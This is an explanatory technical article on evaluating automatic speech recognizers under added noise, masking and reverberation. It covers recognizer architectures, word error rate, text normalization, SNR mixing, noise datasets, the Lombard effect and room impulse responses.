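# Testing speech recognition under noise, reverberation and masking, and measuring the results by speaker group

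## How speech recognizers work and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Speech recognizers, the systems that do this, are used for dictation, video captions, voice assistants and meeting transcripts. They make few mistakes on a professionally read audiobook and many more on a dinner party recorded from across the room. They also make more mistakes for some speakers than for others. To study the effects of bad sound, researchers damage recordings in controlled ways, by adding noise, simulating room echoes or deleting stretches of speech, and count how many more words the recognizer gets wrong. To study differences between speakers, they count errors separately by accent, ethnicity, gender or age. Few experiments do both, so it is much less clear whether bad sound widens the gaps between groups.

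### From sound to spectrogram

A microphone turns the changing air pressure at one point into a series of numbers, the waveform. Speech recognizers commonly work with 16,000 of these numbers per second. The power of a stretch of sound is the average of their squares. Powers vary over a wide range, so engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). The difference between two powers in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂). A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power, 20 dB is a factor of 100, 60 dB is a factor of a million, and 0 dB means the two powers are equal. The signal-to-noise ratio is the difference in decibels between the power of the speech and the power of the noise behind it, and it does not depend on how loudly someone plays the recording.

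It is hard to tell from a waveform which sounds a person made, because a vowel and an "s" differ mainly in which frequencies carry their energy. A spectrogram shows this difference by dividing the recording into short, overlapping windows and giving the power in each frequency band for each window, like an image with time along one side and frequency along the other. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes the version used as input to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Each window lasts 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. Each window gives the logarithm of the power in 80 bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch, so one second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers.

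### Three kinds of recognizer

Every recognizer discussed here begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns the waveform or spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. Each vector describes a short stretch of sound, taking into account the sound around it. After the encoder, the designs differ mainly in how much information about language they use.

The simplest design maps each vector straight to a character. A well-known example is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), built at Facebook AI. Its network takes the raw waveform, produces a vector about every 20 milliseconds, and for each vector gives a probability to every letter and to the boundary between words. This makes about 50 symbols per second, far more than anyone speaks. To shorten the output, the training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds a "blank" symbol, merges repeated symbols and then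 drops the blanks. The series h, h, e, l, blank, l, o, o becomes "hello"; without the blank, the two l's would merge and give "helo".

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that in CTC, given the audio, the choice at each step does not depend on the characters chosen at other steps. This is a weakness because nothing in the rule favours a real word over a phonetic misspelling. After training on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, wav2vec 2.0 wrote "coud" for "could" and "now" for "know". Its word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words it got wrong) was 40.2% on the easier test portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Baevski and colleagues then added a separate language model, a system trained on text to estimate which words are likely to follow which, and the rate fell to 4.8%. With 960 hours of transcribed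 speech, adding a language model lowered the rate only from 2.2% to 1.8%. Given enough examples, an encoder evidently learns a good deal of spelling even without a separate language model.

Encoder-decoder recognizers such as Whisper have a second network, the decoder, which writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from the encoder's vectors and the text already written, so in training it also becomes a language model. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of these transcripts named the person speaking, and early models learned to insert plausible names that were almost always wrong. The team corrected this by training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

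More recent designs use a large language model (LLM), already trained on large amounts of text, as the decoder. An adapter between the encoder and the LLM shortens the sequence of vectors and converts them to the form in which the LLM represents words. The system in *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) reduces 100 spectrogram columns per second to 10 vectors before they reach the LLM. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar layout whose encoder emits 12.5 vectors per second, and argues that an LLM's knowledge of language and the world helps with noise, names and long recordings. A system can also combine kinds of decoder. The one in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) adds a small CTC branch to an LLM decoder and uses the branch's draft transcript to help find specialized vocabulary.

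| Recognizer | How it produces text | Where its knowledge of language comes from |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | One symbol about every 20 ms, then the CTC rule | Transcribed speech only, unless the user adds a language model |
| Whisper | A decoder, token by token | The transcripts of its training audio |
| Qwen3-ASR, Granite-speech | A pretrained LLM, token by token | Large text collections, then transcripts |

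Saon and colleagues compared the word error rates of their CTC encoder with and without the LLM. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud on their own devices, adding the LLM lowered the rate from 14.5% to 9.5%, a reduction of about a third. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, it lowered the rate from 31.0% to 27.6%, a reduction of about a ninth. Meetings differ from read sentences in more than sound, but the smaller reduction is what one would expect if knowledge of language can only partly replace information missing from the audio.

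The older designs are still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets. The systems with the best average accuracy had transformer decoders, while CTC systems were among the fastest.

### Why the same decoder repairs and invents

Suppose a recognizer has two candidates for a recording, "close the door" and "close the drawer", and the first is ten times as common in text. If the speaker clearly said "drawer", the sound might favour it by a thousand to one. Multiplying this by the one-to-ten odds from the text gives a hundred to one for "drawer", the right word. If noise weakens the evidence from the sound to two to one, the combined odds become five to one for "door", and the recognizer outputs a fluent but wrong sentence. If the speaker had said "door", the same preference for the more common phrase would have helped the recognizer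 identify the word despite the noise.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a transcript given the audio is proportional to the probability of the audio given the transcript, times the probability of the transcript alone. Modern decoders do not calculate the two factors separately, but the rule is still a useful guide to their behaviour. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) applies it to recognizers with LLM decoders, where the result depends more on the language model's prior probabilities when the encoder's output barely distinguishes one candidate transcript from another.

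*HalluAudio* (2026) reports that many audio-language models produced specific, well-formed sentences even when given a clip without intelligible speech. Researchers call such output hallucination. The term also covers loops, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase. Each token depends on the previous ones, so repeating a phrase can make further repetition more likely. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds unintended translation and the loss of large parts of a transcript to the list of failures. Its method gives the audio more weight when choosing among candidates that the model already considers plausible, without changing the model itself. On four LLM-based recognizers, this removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the hallucinations flagged by the paper's detector, so the recording probably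 still held usable evidence in many of those cases.

A correct transcript does not show whether the model recognized a word from its sound or predicted it from context. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) proposes a test that replaces the stretch of audio containing a word and measures how far the model's log probability for that word falls. A small fall means that the model could predict the word almost as well from the surrounding words and sounds.

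How often a recognizer loops also depends on the settings used to generate the text. Radford and colleagues found loops more frequent under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, than under beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts. They also have Whisper try again, with some randomness, when its output compresses unusually well, a sign of repetition. Together with other safeguards, this lowered the average error rate on long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which covers all three kinds of recognizer, uses greedy decoding throughout. This makes the comparison uniform and repeatable, but the recognizers may loop more than they would in a carefully configured product.

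### Word error rate

The standard score compares a recognizer's output with a correct transcript, the reference. Word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%,

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. Here is a short invented example with one error of each type:

| Reference | she | left | the | keys | on | the | kitchen | table | – |
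|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | left | the | bees | on | – | kitchen | table | today |
| Error | | | | S | | D | | | I |

The reference has eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Comparing the two sentences position by position would give four errors, because the missing "the" shifts everything after it. Scoring software avoids this by searching for the alignment that needs the fewest edits.

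To score a whole test set, testers usually divide the total errors by the total number of reference words. Averaging the scores of individual recordings can give a very different figure. If one recording has two words and another has 18, with one error in each, the pooled WER is 2/20, or 10%, but the average of the two separate scores is about 28%.

WER can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert any number of words while N stays fixed. Ginjala and colleagues give an example in which the speaker read a ten-word sentence about an officer named Boyd and Whisper returned "the 1st day of" three times. Ten of the twelve output words count as substitutions and two as insertions, so the WER is 120%. WER can also exceed 100% across a whole test set. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) reports that the WER of one recognizer, Canary, was 205 percentage points higher on accented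 Spanish than on clean Spanish audiobooks. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of reference words, so Canary must have inserted more than one extra word for every word spoken.

A very low WER may depend as much on the reference transcript as on the recognizer. According to *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, current systems have reached the limit set by annotation errors on several test sets.

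### Text normalization

WER counts any difference in spelling or format as an error. If the reference is "he was born in nineteen eighty four" and the output is "he was born in 1984", the recognizer has made no real mistake, but it is charged with one substitution and two deletions in seven words, a WER of 43%. Testers therefore normalize both texts before comparing them. The normalizer released with Whisper, which Ginjala and colleagues also used, removes capitals and punctuation, unifies number formats and expands contractions ("she'll" becomes "she will"). On several datasets, Radford and colleagues found that normalization cut WER by up to half, often because of a quirk in the reference transcripts.

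These rules involve choices. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark for African speech that switches between languages, deletes fillers such as "um" and "uh" because human transcribers and recognizers both write them inconsistently. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that number formats change the denominator. The sentence about 1984 has seven words with the year spelled out and five with digits, so one real mistake, "torn" for "born", gives an error rate of 14% in the first format and 20% in the second.

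A normalizer can also favour the system it was made for. Radford and colleagues compared the Whisper normalizer with an independent one. The two agreed on most datasets, but on three the Whisper normalizer lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than that of other models. Formatting differences counted as errors can also distort comparisons between speaker groups. If they add five percentage points to every group's WER, groups at 5% and 10% move to 10% and 15%, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5 although recognition is unchanged.

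### Naturally noisy and deliberately degraded recordings

Testers can look for recordings that are already difficult, or take good ones and damage them by a known amount.

Natural recordings are realistic. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same WER on clean LibriSpeech, 2.7%. Whisper's WER was 9.0% on Common Voice and 25.5% on CHiME-6, a set of dinner-party recordings, while wav2vec 2.0's was 29.9% and 65.8%. A test confined to clean audiobooks would have missed this difference. But the natural recordings do not show why the two systems differed. As Shah and colleagues note, Common Voice mixes the noise of cheap microphones, background sound and non-native pronunciation, in amounts that nobody controlled or fully recorded. Any of these could be responsible, as could vocabulary or a mismatch with the training data.

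Some natural recordings come closer to an experiment. The AMI corpus contains meetings recorded with both headsets and a distant microphone, and Whisper's WER was 16.9% on the headset audio and 36.4% on the distant audio. The conversations are of the same kind, but distance adds echo, noise and other people's voices all at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Testers can isolate a cause of errors by degrading recordings in a controlled way. For example, they transcribe a recording before and after adding noise at a chosen level. The speaker, words and microphone stay the same, so the added noise accounts for the rise in WER. Shah and colleagues used this method to examine Canary, which then led the Open ASR Leaderboard but ranked only fifth for robustness on their benchmark. They tested one kind of damage at a time and traced the weakness to echo, real room acoustics,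 and changes of speed and pitch, which an average over natural datasets could not have shown.

Such a test cannot establish how often the damage occurs in real use, or whether the simulation resembles real use closely enough. People raise their voices in a noisy room, for example, but adding noise to a recording made in a quiet room does not reproduce this change. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they applied each synthetic degradation in isolation, whereas a real kitchen has echo and noise at once.

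Another difficulty is that an LLM decoder may have been trained on the exact test sentences, since LibriSpeech's text comes from Project Gutenberg and, according to Ginjala and colleagues, Common Voice's comes from Wikipedia. They argue that LLM-based systems keep their lead even under severe deletion of audio, where memorized text could not help. This argument is not fully convincing, because their harshest setting removes 30% of the audio, and the remaining 70% could be enough to cue a memorized sentence.

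In these experiments, "clean" speech is the original recording, before the tester alters it. LibriSpeech audiobook recordings are close to studio quality, but Common Voice recordings may already contain fan noise, street noise or the effects of a poor microphone, in addition to whatever the tester adds.

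## Additive noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

*A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition* (de Groot, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most datasets for developing or testing noise-robust recognizers consist of clean speech mixed with noise on a computer. The noise is additive, meaning the tester sums the two waveforms sample by sample and leaves the speech itself unchanged. Sounds that reach a microphone together add up in the same way, so the method is physically reasonable, provided the noise would not have changed how the person spoke.

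### Mixing at a chosen level

To produce a mixture with a given signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a tester

1. chooses a noise recording with the same sampling rate as the speech;
2. cuts a random stretch of it to the length of the speech, or repeats it if it is too short;
3. measures the power of each, P_speech and P_noise;
4. multiplies the noise by a factor g that brings the ratio to the target;
5. adds the scaled noise to the speech;
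6. checks that the sum stays within the range the file can hold, and turns the whole mixture down if it does not.

Only the fourth step needs algebra. Multiplying a waveform by g multiplies its power by g², so the mixture has the right SNR when P_speech / (g² × P_noise) = 10^(SNR/10). Solving for g gives

g = √( P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)) ).

Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1 and the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.05. Power is the square of RMS amplitude, so their powers are 0.01 and 0.0025, and the SNR before scaling is about 6 dB. For a target of 10 dB, g is √(0.01 / (0.0025 × 10)) = √0.4, or about 0.63, which reduces the RMS amplitude of the noise to about 0.032. For 20 dB, g would be 0.2. For 0 dB, it would be 2, which gives the noise the same RMS amplitude as the speech.

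The last step scales the mixture to prevent clipping. Samples in a digital recording commonly lie between −1 and 1. If a speech sample of 0.8 is added to a noise sample of 0.4, the sum is 1.2, and saving the file cuts it to 1. This flattens the peaks of the waveform, a distortion that the SNR does not measure. Reducing the amplitude of the whole mixture by a quarter avoids the problem and keeps the SNR the same, because it scales speech and noise equally. In *A scalable noisy speech dataset and online subjective test framework*, Reddy, Beyrami and colleagues (2019) set all their files to the same level, 25 dB below full scale.

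Because the second step is random, two testers with the same noise collection and SNR can produce different test sets. A tester comparing speaker groups can reduce the effect of this randomness by using the same noise excerpts for every group.

### How much of the file counts as speech

The result also depends on how the tester measures P_speech. If a ten-second recording contains five seconds of speech and five of silence, its average power over the whole file is half the average over the speech alone, or 3 dB lower. A tester who sets the SNR to 10 dB using the whole-file average therefore gets 13 dB during speech, or 16 dB if speech fills only a quarter of the file. In general, the SNR during speech is higher than the nominal SNR by −10 × log₁₀(a) dB, where a is the fraction of the file that contains speech.

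This could bias a comparison between speakers. If speech fills 50% of one group's recordings and 80% of another's, perhaps because the first group pauses longer, a test at the same nominal signal-to-noise ratio is about 2 dB easier for the first group.

Measuring the active speech level removes this discrepancy. Software tracks the power of the recording over time, marks the stretches above a threshold as active, includes the brief gaps between words, and averages the power over the active time only. The threshold has to adapt to the level of each recording, or a quiet speaker's words would count as silence. The International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation P.56 standardizes one such method.

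Noise recordings can also contain silence. If a door slam lasts half a second in an otherwise silent ten-second clip, the slam's power is 20 times the clip's average, or 13 dB higher. When the clip is mixed with speech at a nominal SNR of 10 dB, the slam is therefore 3 dB stronger than the speech. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Reddy, Gopal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by calculating the SNR only from segments in which speech and noise are both active. *WHAM!* (Wichern, Antognini and colleagues, 2019) uses a loudness scale that is closer to human perception and leaves out silent stretches.

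Other testers fix the amplitude of the noise instead of the SNR, as *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti) did with white noise. Unless the testers first equalize the loudness of the recordings, a voice recorded 10 dB more quietly than another has an SNR 10 dB lower. For all these reasons, two papers that both report an SNR of 10 dB may have tested at levels several decibels apart.

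### Collections of recorded noise

Few testers record their own noise. *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015) is a collection of music, speech and noise assembled to train software that detects when someone is talking. Only about 6 of its 109 hours are noise in the everyday sense, such as fax machines, dial tones, thunder and footsteps. The rest is music and speech, so "MUSAN noise" can mean different things in different papers.

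*DEMAND* (Thiemann, Ito and Vincent, 2013) contains recordings of whole scenes, including a kitchen, a subway car, a river and a university restaurant at lunchtime. Sixteen microphones recorded each scene simultaneously, so the 18 five-minute scenes provide only 90 minutes of distinct noise for testing single-microphone recognition. The recordings preserve how loud each place was. Scaling them all to the same SNR discards this information, so at 0 dB a living room is as loud, relative to the speech, as a busy subway station.

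The noise in the WHAM! collection comes from coffee shops, restaurants, bars and other places around San Francisco. Wichern and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of the material in which a bystander's speech stood out too clearly. This is useful for testing recognizers, because correctly transcribing the bystander would count as insertion errors. The team also recorded conversations in some of the same places to find out which SNRs occur there, and chose a range of −6 to +3 dB. *Unifying Speech Enhancement and Separation with Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports an average SNR of −2 dB for mixtures in which other researchers added the noise to pairs of overlapping LibriSpeech voices.

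In Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues add WHAM! and other noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. Even the noisiest level, 10 dB, is milder than the easiest mixtures in WHAM! itself. This range may be fair for testing dictation into a phone held close to the mouth, but it is of little use for judging recognition through a microphone on a café table.

In 2019, Reddy and colleagues released the Microsoft Scalable Noisy Speech Dataset (MS-SNSD) with scripts that mix any speech with any noise at any SNR. *A Benchmarking on Cloud based Speech-To-Text Services for French Speech* (2021) describes a test with this noise at five SNRs from 40 down to 0 dB. The testers kept 96 of the 181 noise files so that no type of noise would dominate. ESC-50, which Karol Piczak published in 2015, contains short clips of barking dogs, rain and other sounds. It is used mainly to train and test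 sound classifiers, but its clips are also easy to mix with speech.

| Collection | Noise | Origin | Licence | SNRs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | 929 noise files, about 42 hours of music, 60 hours of speech | Downloads from public websites | Public domain or Creative Commons, commercial use allowed | 10 to 40 dB (Shah and colleagues) |
| DEMAND | 18 scenes of 5 minutes | Recorded in and near Rennes, France | Creative Commons, adaptations under the same terms | No fixed range |
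| WHAM! | About 80 hours from 44 places | Recorded in the San Francisco Bay Area | Creative Commons, non-commercial | −6 to +3 dB in the original mixtures |
| MS-SNSD | 14 types, 10 training recordings of each | DEMAND and the website Freesound | Licences that allow reuse | 0 to 40 dB in the French test |
| ESC-50 | 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes | Freesound | Creative Commons, non-commercial | 10 to 40 dB (Shah and colleagues) |

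These collections overlap. MS-SNSD takes clips from DEMAND, and three of the five draw on Freesound. A recognizer trained on one collection may therefore have been trained on some of the noise in another, so good results on both are not entirely independent evidence.

### Why equal ratios are not equally hard

The SNR is one number for a whole recording, and it does not show how the noise is distributed over frequency and time. Vowels carry most of the power of speech, mainly at low frequencies, while consonants such as "s" and "f" are weaker and higher in frequency. In a slightly exaggerated example, a voice has 99% of its power in a low band and 1% in a high band, and the noise has a tenth of the voice's total power, so the SNR is 10 dB. If the noise is engine rumble that stays in the low band, the SNR there is 10 dB and the noise does not mask these consonants. If the noise splits its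 power equally between the bands, the SNR is 13 dB in the low band and −7 dB in the high one, and the noise probably masks them.

White noise, a hiss with equal power at every frequency, is close to the second case. The noise of air conditioners, copiers and vacuum cleaners is less evenly spread over frequency but almost constant in time, so a system can estimate it during a pause and compensate for it during speech. Wiener filtering, a classic noise-reduction method that works this way, brought decent improvements on steady noise in tests by Reddy and colleagues. Music changes constantly, and singing adds words. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, has its power at the same frequencies as the voice to be transcribed and sometimes contains a recognizable word from a bystander.

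Listener ratings provide some evidence of which noises are worst. Ten people rated the quality of each of 5,500 noisy clips from MS-SNSD on a five-point scale. Clips with babble, a neighbour's speech or public announcements received the lowest ratings. Across the clips in the study, which included versions cleaned by noise-reduction software, the correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.56.

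Noise that annoys listeners does not necessarily cause recognition errors, so testers have to count the errors to learn which noises cause them. Among the Dutch recordings that de Groot and colleagues made in four public buildings, those from an exhibition hall had the lowest scores on an automatic quality estimate. Google's Chirp 3 recognizer had a WER of 9.8% there, against 10.1% to 11.9% in the other three buildings, and the differences were not statistically significant.

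### From Aurora-2 to Whisper

In 2000, Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce published Aurora-2, a set of spoken digit strings mixed with noise from subways, cars, crowds and other sources at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −5 dB. It let laboratories compare their results, but only on a vocabulary of eleven words. Shah and colleagues consider the speech in benchmarks of that era too simple for modern recognizers.

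The CHiME challenges, which began in 2011, gradually moved towards real noise. For the third, in 2015, people read newspaper sentences aloud on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. The organizers also recorded background noise in these places for simulated mixtures. *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025) describes the café noise as a blend of other people's speech, clinking tableware and occasional music, and the bus noise as mainly engine noise and voices. Later rounds used dinner parties and office meetings. *Summary of the NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (Abramovski, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2025) reviews a recent task that had 315 real meetings from 30 environments, with 1,000 hours of simulated meetings for training.

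In 2022 Radford and colleagues used the older method to test Whisper, adding white noise and the noise of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech audiobooks. They plotted WER against SNR for Whisper and 14 other recognizers, most of them trained on LibriSpeech. At 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of the others were more accurate than Whisper. Their error rates rose faster than Whisper's as the noise increased, and in pub noise below 10 dB Whisper had the lowest error rate. The ranking on clean speech therefore did not predict the ranking in noise.

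*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* summarizes several later experiments that gave people and recognizers the same tests. In one, Whisper's large-v3 model transcribed more accurately than native listeners in most noise conditions but only equalled them in pub noise. In another, on English spoken by second-language speakers, a large Whisper model matched or surpassed listeners only when the SNR was favourable.

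People and speech recognizers also made different kinds of errors. Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff tested people, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper in 2024, and AlphaGalileo's press release *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes their findings. Listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, whereas Whisper usually wrote a grammatical sentence and sometimes filled the gaps with completely wrong information. This fits the systems' designs, since only Whisper has a decoder that learned to continue a text.

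### Recent results in noise

Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) made the widest recent comparison of noise types across languages in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*. They added white noise or DEMAND recordings of offices, cafés and traffic to English, Italian and German sentences from Common Voice, over a range of SNRs. They tested several versions of Whisper, Conformer-family models and QuartzNet, an older and much smaller network, all without noise reduction or further training. Larger models were generally more robust to noise, and recognition was more stable in Italian and German than in English.

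To interpret the results at extreme noise levels, the three authors calculated the proportion of "glimpses", the small patches of time and frequency where the speech is audible above the noise. As in the two-band example, two mixtures with the same SNR can have very different numbers of glimpses. When hardly any remain, a failure is due more to the lack of audible speech than to a weakness in the recognizer.

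Katkov and colleagues suggest that Italian and German were more stable because their spelling follows pronunciation more regularly. This is plausible, since a recognizer that hears an unfamiliar Italian word correctly can usually spell it. But the languages also differed even without added noise. In the group's earlier study, on an older release of Common Voice, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 11% on the original English recordings and 6% on both the Italian and the German ones. The speakers, sentences, microphones and training data also differ between languages. A better test of the spelling hypothesis would count errors in sounds as well as words. If English remained less stable when scored by sound, spelling could not be the whole explanation.

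The earlier study also found that, for nearly all the models, the WER on English rose almost linearly with the amplitude of the white noise. Decibels are logarithmic, so this relationship becomes a curve when plotted against SNR. Going from 40 to 30 dB raises the noise amplitude from 1% to about 3% of the speech amplitude, while going from 10 to 0 dB raises it from 32% to 100%. If WER rises linearly with amplitude, the second step increases it more than 30 times as much as the first. A test at 40, 30 and 20 dB may therefore find little increase in WER because it leaves out the louder noise.

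The underlying speech can affect error rates as much as the noise does. *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models* reports WERs for two recognizers on three sets of Telugu recordings, all with ESC-50 noise added. The wav2vec model did better on Common Voice, with 11.7% against 13.0% for Whisper. Whisper did better on recordings made for speech synthesis, with 15.2% against 25.0%, and on the third set, with 13.3% against 18.4%. The paper attributes Whisper's overall advantage to its large and varied training data. Because these are error rates in noise rather than increases over clean speech, they reflect both robustness to noise and general accuracy on each set.

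A recognizer may do well on a noisy version of a public test set partly because it is already familiar with that test set. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open models on two public test sets. The highest-scoring models often reproduced mistakes in the reference transcript that the audio contradicted, and they sometimes supplied the correct number after the researchers had silenced it. In several models, this behaviour persisted when the researchers added noise or reverberation. New recordings, even from the same kind of source, are therefore a safer basis for a noise test.

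### How people speak in noise

The Lombard effect is the mostly involuntary change in how people speak in a noisy place, such as a loud bar. They raise their voices and change their pitch and inflection. *Effects of Lombard Reflex on the Performance of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement* (2018) gives two reasons for it: people adjust their voices to how well they hear themselves, and they adapt their speaking style so that others can understand them.

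Tests with added noise leave out the Lombard effect. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, define the acoustical environment as everything that alters the speech signal between the speaker's mouth and its digital form. This definition also excludes the Lombard effect, which happens before the sound leaves the mouth.

Choosing a higher SNR can imitate a louder voice, because SNR depends only on the ratio of speech power to noise power, but it cannot imitate the other ways speech changes in noise. When Wichern and colleagues recorded conversations for WHAM!, people in louder places spoke up or moved closer together, so the range of SNRs stayed about the same, but many other properties of the speech changed.

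To study these changes separately, researchers can play noise to the speaker through headphones, which keeps it out of the recording. The Lombard GRID corpus contains recordings of 54 people, who each read 50 six-word sentences in quiet and 50 while hearing noise at 80 dB. Mixing the same noise into both kinds of recording at the same SNR would show how much the speaker's reaction affects recognition. *Deep Speech* (2014), a paper on an early neural recognizer from the Chinese company Baidu, describes using the same method, with loud noise, so that the training data would include these changes.

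Leaving out the Lombard effect may make a test too hard or too easy. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) reviews the few earlier audio-only experiments. Models trained on ordinary speech with added noise did significantly worse when the noisy speech was Lombard speech, so a simulated test would have been too easy for them. But models trained and tested on noisy Lombard speech did better than models trained and tested on noisy ordinary speech, which suggests that Lombard speech is easier to recognize once a model has been trained on it. Whisper and its successors were trained on huge amounts of internet audio, which must include some people talking over noise, so the older result may not apply to them.

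Adding noise to speech recorded in quiet leaves out the changes speakers make to their speech in a noisy room. This omission affects comparisons between speaker groups only if the groups change their speech differently, and a test with added noise cannot show whether they do.

### Simulated and real noisy speech

A synthetic mixture lacks both the speaker's reaction to the noise and the shared acoustics of a real recording. Reddy and colleagues explain in their account of the 2020 noise-suppression challenge that synthetic mixtures combine speech and noise from different microphones in different rooms, whereas in a real recording both pass through the same microphone and the same acoustics. In the challenge's final round, listeners rated seven noise-suppression systems on a five-point scale. The systems improved the ratings of synthetic mixtures without echo by 0.63 to 0.94 points, but those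 of real recordings by only 0.44 to 0.57. The mixing method alone does not explain this gap, because the real recordings also contained echo and came from other speakers and devices. The ratings also measure sound quality rather than recognition errors.

De Groot and colleagues recently tested eight recognizers on speech recorded in real noise. They asked 80 people in an exhibition venue and three university buildings to talk about a topic or describe a picture, usually 1 to 1.5 metres from the microphones. Average WERs ranged from 11.2% for Chirp 3 to 62.5% for Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster relative of Whisper large-v3, which came second with 15.8%. Because the same people were not also recorded in a quiet room, the study cannot separate errors caused by noise from those caused by spontaneous Dutch.

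The researchers then tried five methods of removing the noise before recognition. All five raised the median estimated sound quality, but none significantly lowered any recognizer's WER. One simple method, spectral noise gating, raised the WER of a Dutch Conformer model from 21.6% to 94.7%. Earlier studies had found that SGMSE+, the most elaborate of the five, could help recognizers with English speech and artificially added noise. De Groot and colleagues suspect that the language, the type of noise or both explain the difference.

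Artificial mixing probably isn't the whole explanation, because removing noise can also harm recognition on synthetic mixtures. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) evaluates Whisper on Bengali and English speech before and after processing with SAM-Audio, a sound separation model. Its English recordings are synthetic mixtures taken from MS-SNSD. To determine how misleading simulated noise is, a study would need to record the same speakers saying the same sentences in a noisy place and in quiet, then add noise from that place to the quiet recordings at a matching SNR.

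## Reverberation and room impulse responses

Reverberation consists of many delayed, weaker copies of the speaker's own speech, whereas background noise comes from other sources. Part of the sound travels straight from the mouth to the microphone, and the rest arrives later, after bouncing off the walls, the ceiling or a table. Speaking louder helps against the noise of a fan but not against reverberation, because the copies get louder too. Software can estimate steady noise during a pause and compensate for it, but it cannot do this with reverberation, which changes with every syllable.

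### Convolution

A room impulse response (RIR) is what a microphone records when someone plays a very short click at another point in the room. It begins with the click itself and continues with the echoes. Each number in a digital waveform acts like a click of a certain height and sets off its own copy of the RIR, scaled to that height. The microphone records the sum of all these copies. This operation is convolution, written y = h * s, where s is the speech, h is the RIR and y is the reverberant speech. Sample by sample,

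y[n] = Σₖ h[k] × s[n − k].

Suppose the speech has three samples, 1, 2 and 3, and the RIR is 1, 0, 0.5, which represents the direct sound and one echo at half the amplitude two samples later. The direct sound contributes 1, 2, 3, and the echo adds 0.5, 1, 1.5, starting at the third sample. The result is 1, 2, 3.5, 1, 1.5. The echo of the first sample has changed the third, and the recording continues for two samples after the speech ends.

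Acousticians divide an RIR into the direct sound, the early reflections and the late tail. The early reflections arrive within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound and mostly reinforce it. The late tail consists of many overlapping reflections that die away, often over several hundred milliseconds. Since a speech sound often lasts less than 100 milliseconds, the tail of a loud vowel can cover the weaker consonant after it. Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, listened to eight of the reverberant recordings on which a Whisper model made the most errors. The model's mistakes included confusing similar consonants, such as "bad" for "bat", and missing short words such as "the" and "to".

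### Reverberation time and distance

The reverberation time, RT60, is the time sound in a room takes to decay by 60 dB after its source stops. Wallace Sabine's formula estimates it from the size of the room and its surfaces:

RT60 = 0.161 × V / A,

where V is the volume in cubic metres and A is the total absorption, the surface area in square metres times the average fraction of sound energy that the surfaces absorb at each reflection. A room of 5 × 4 × 3 metres has a volume of 60 m³ and a surface area of 94 m². If the surfaces absorb 30% on average, A is 28.2 and RT60 is about 0.34 seconds. If they absorb only 10%, as they might in a bare room with hard walls, A is 9.4 and RT60 is about 1.0 second.

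*Treble10* (Mullins, Götz and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten furnished rooms with reverberation times typical of ordinary rooms, from 0.19 seconds in a small meeting room to 0.87 seconds in a living room.

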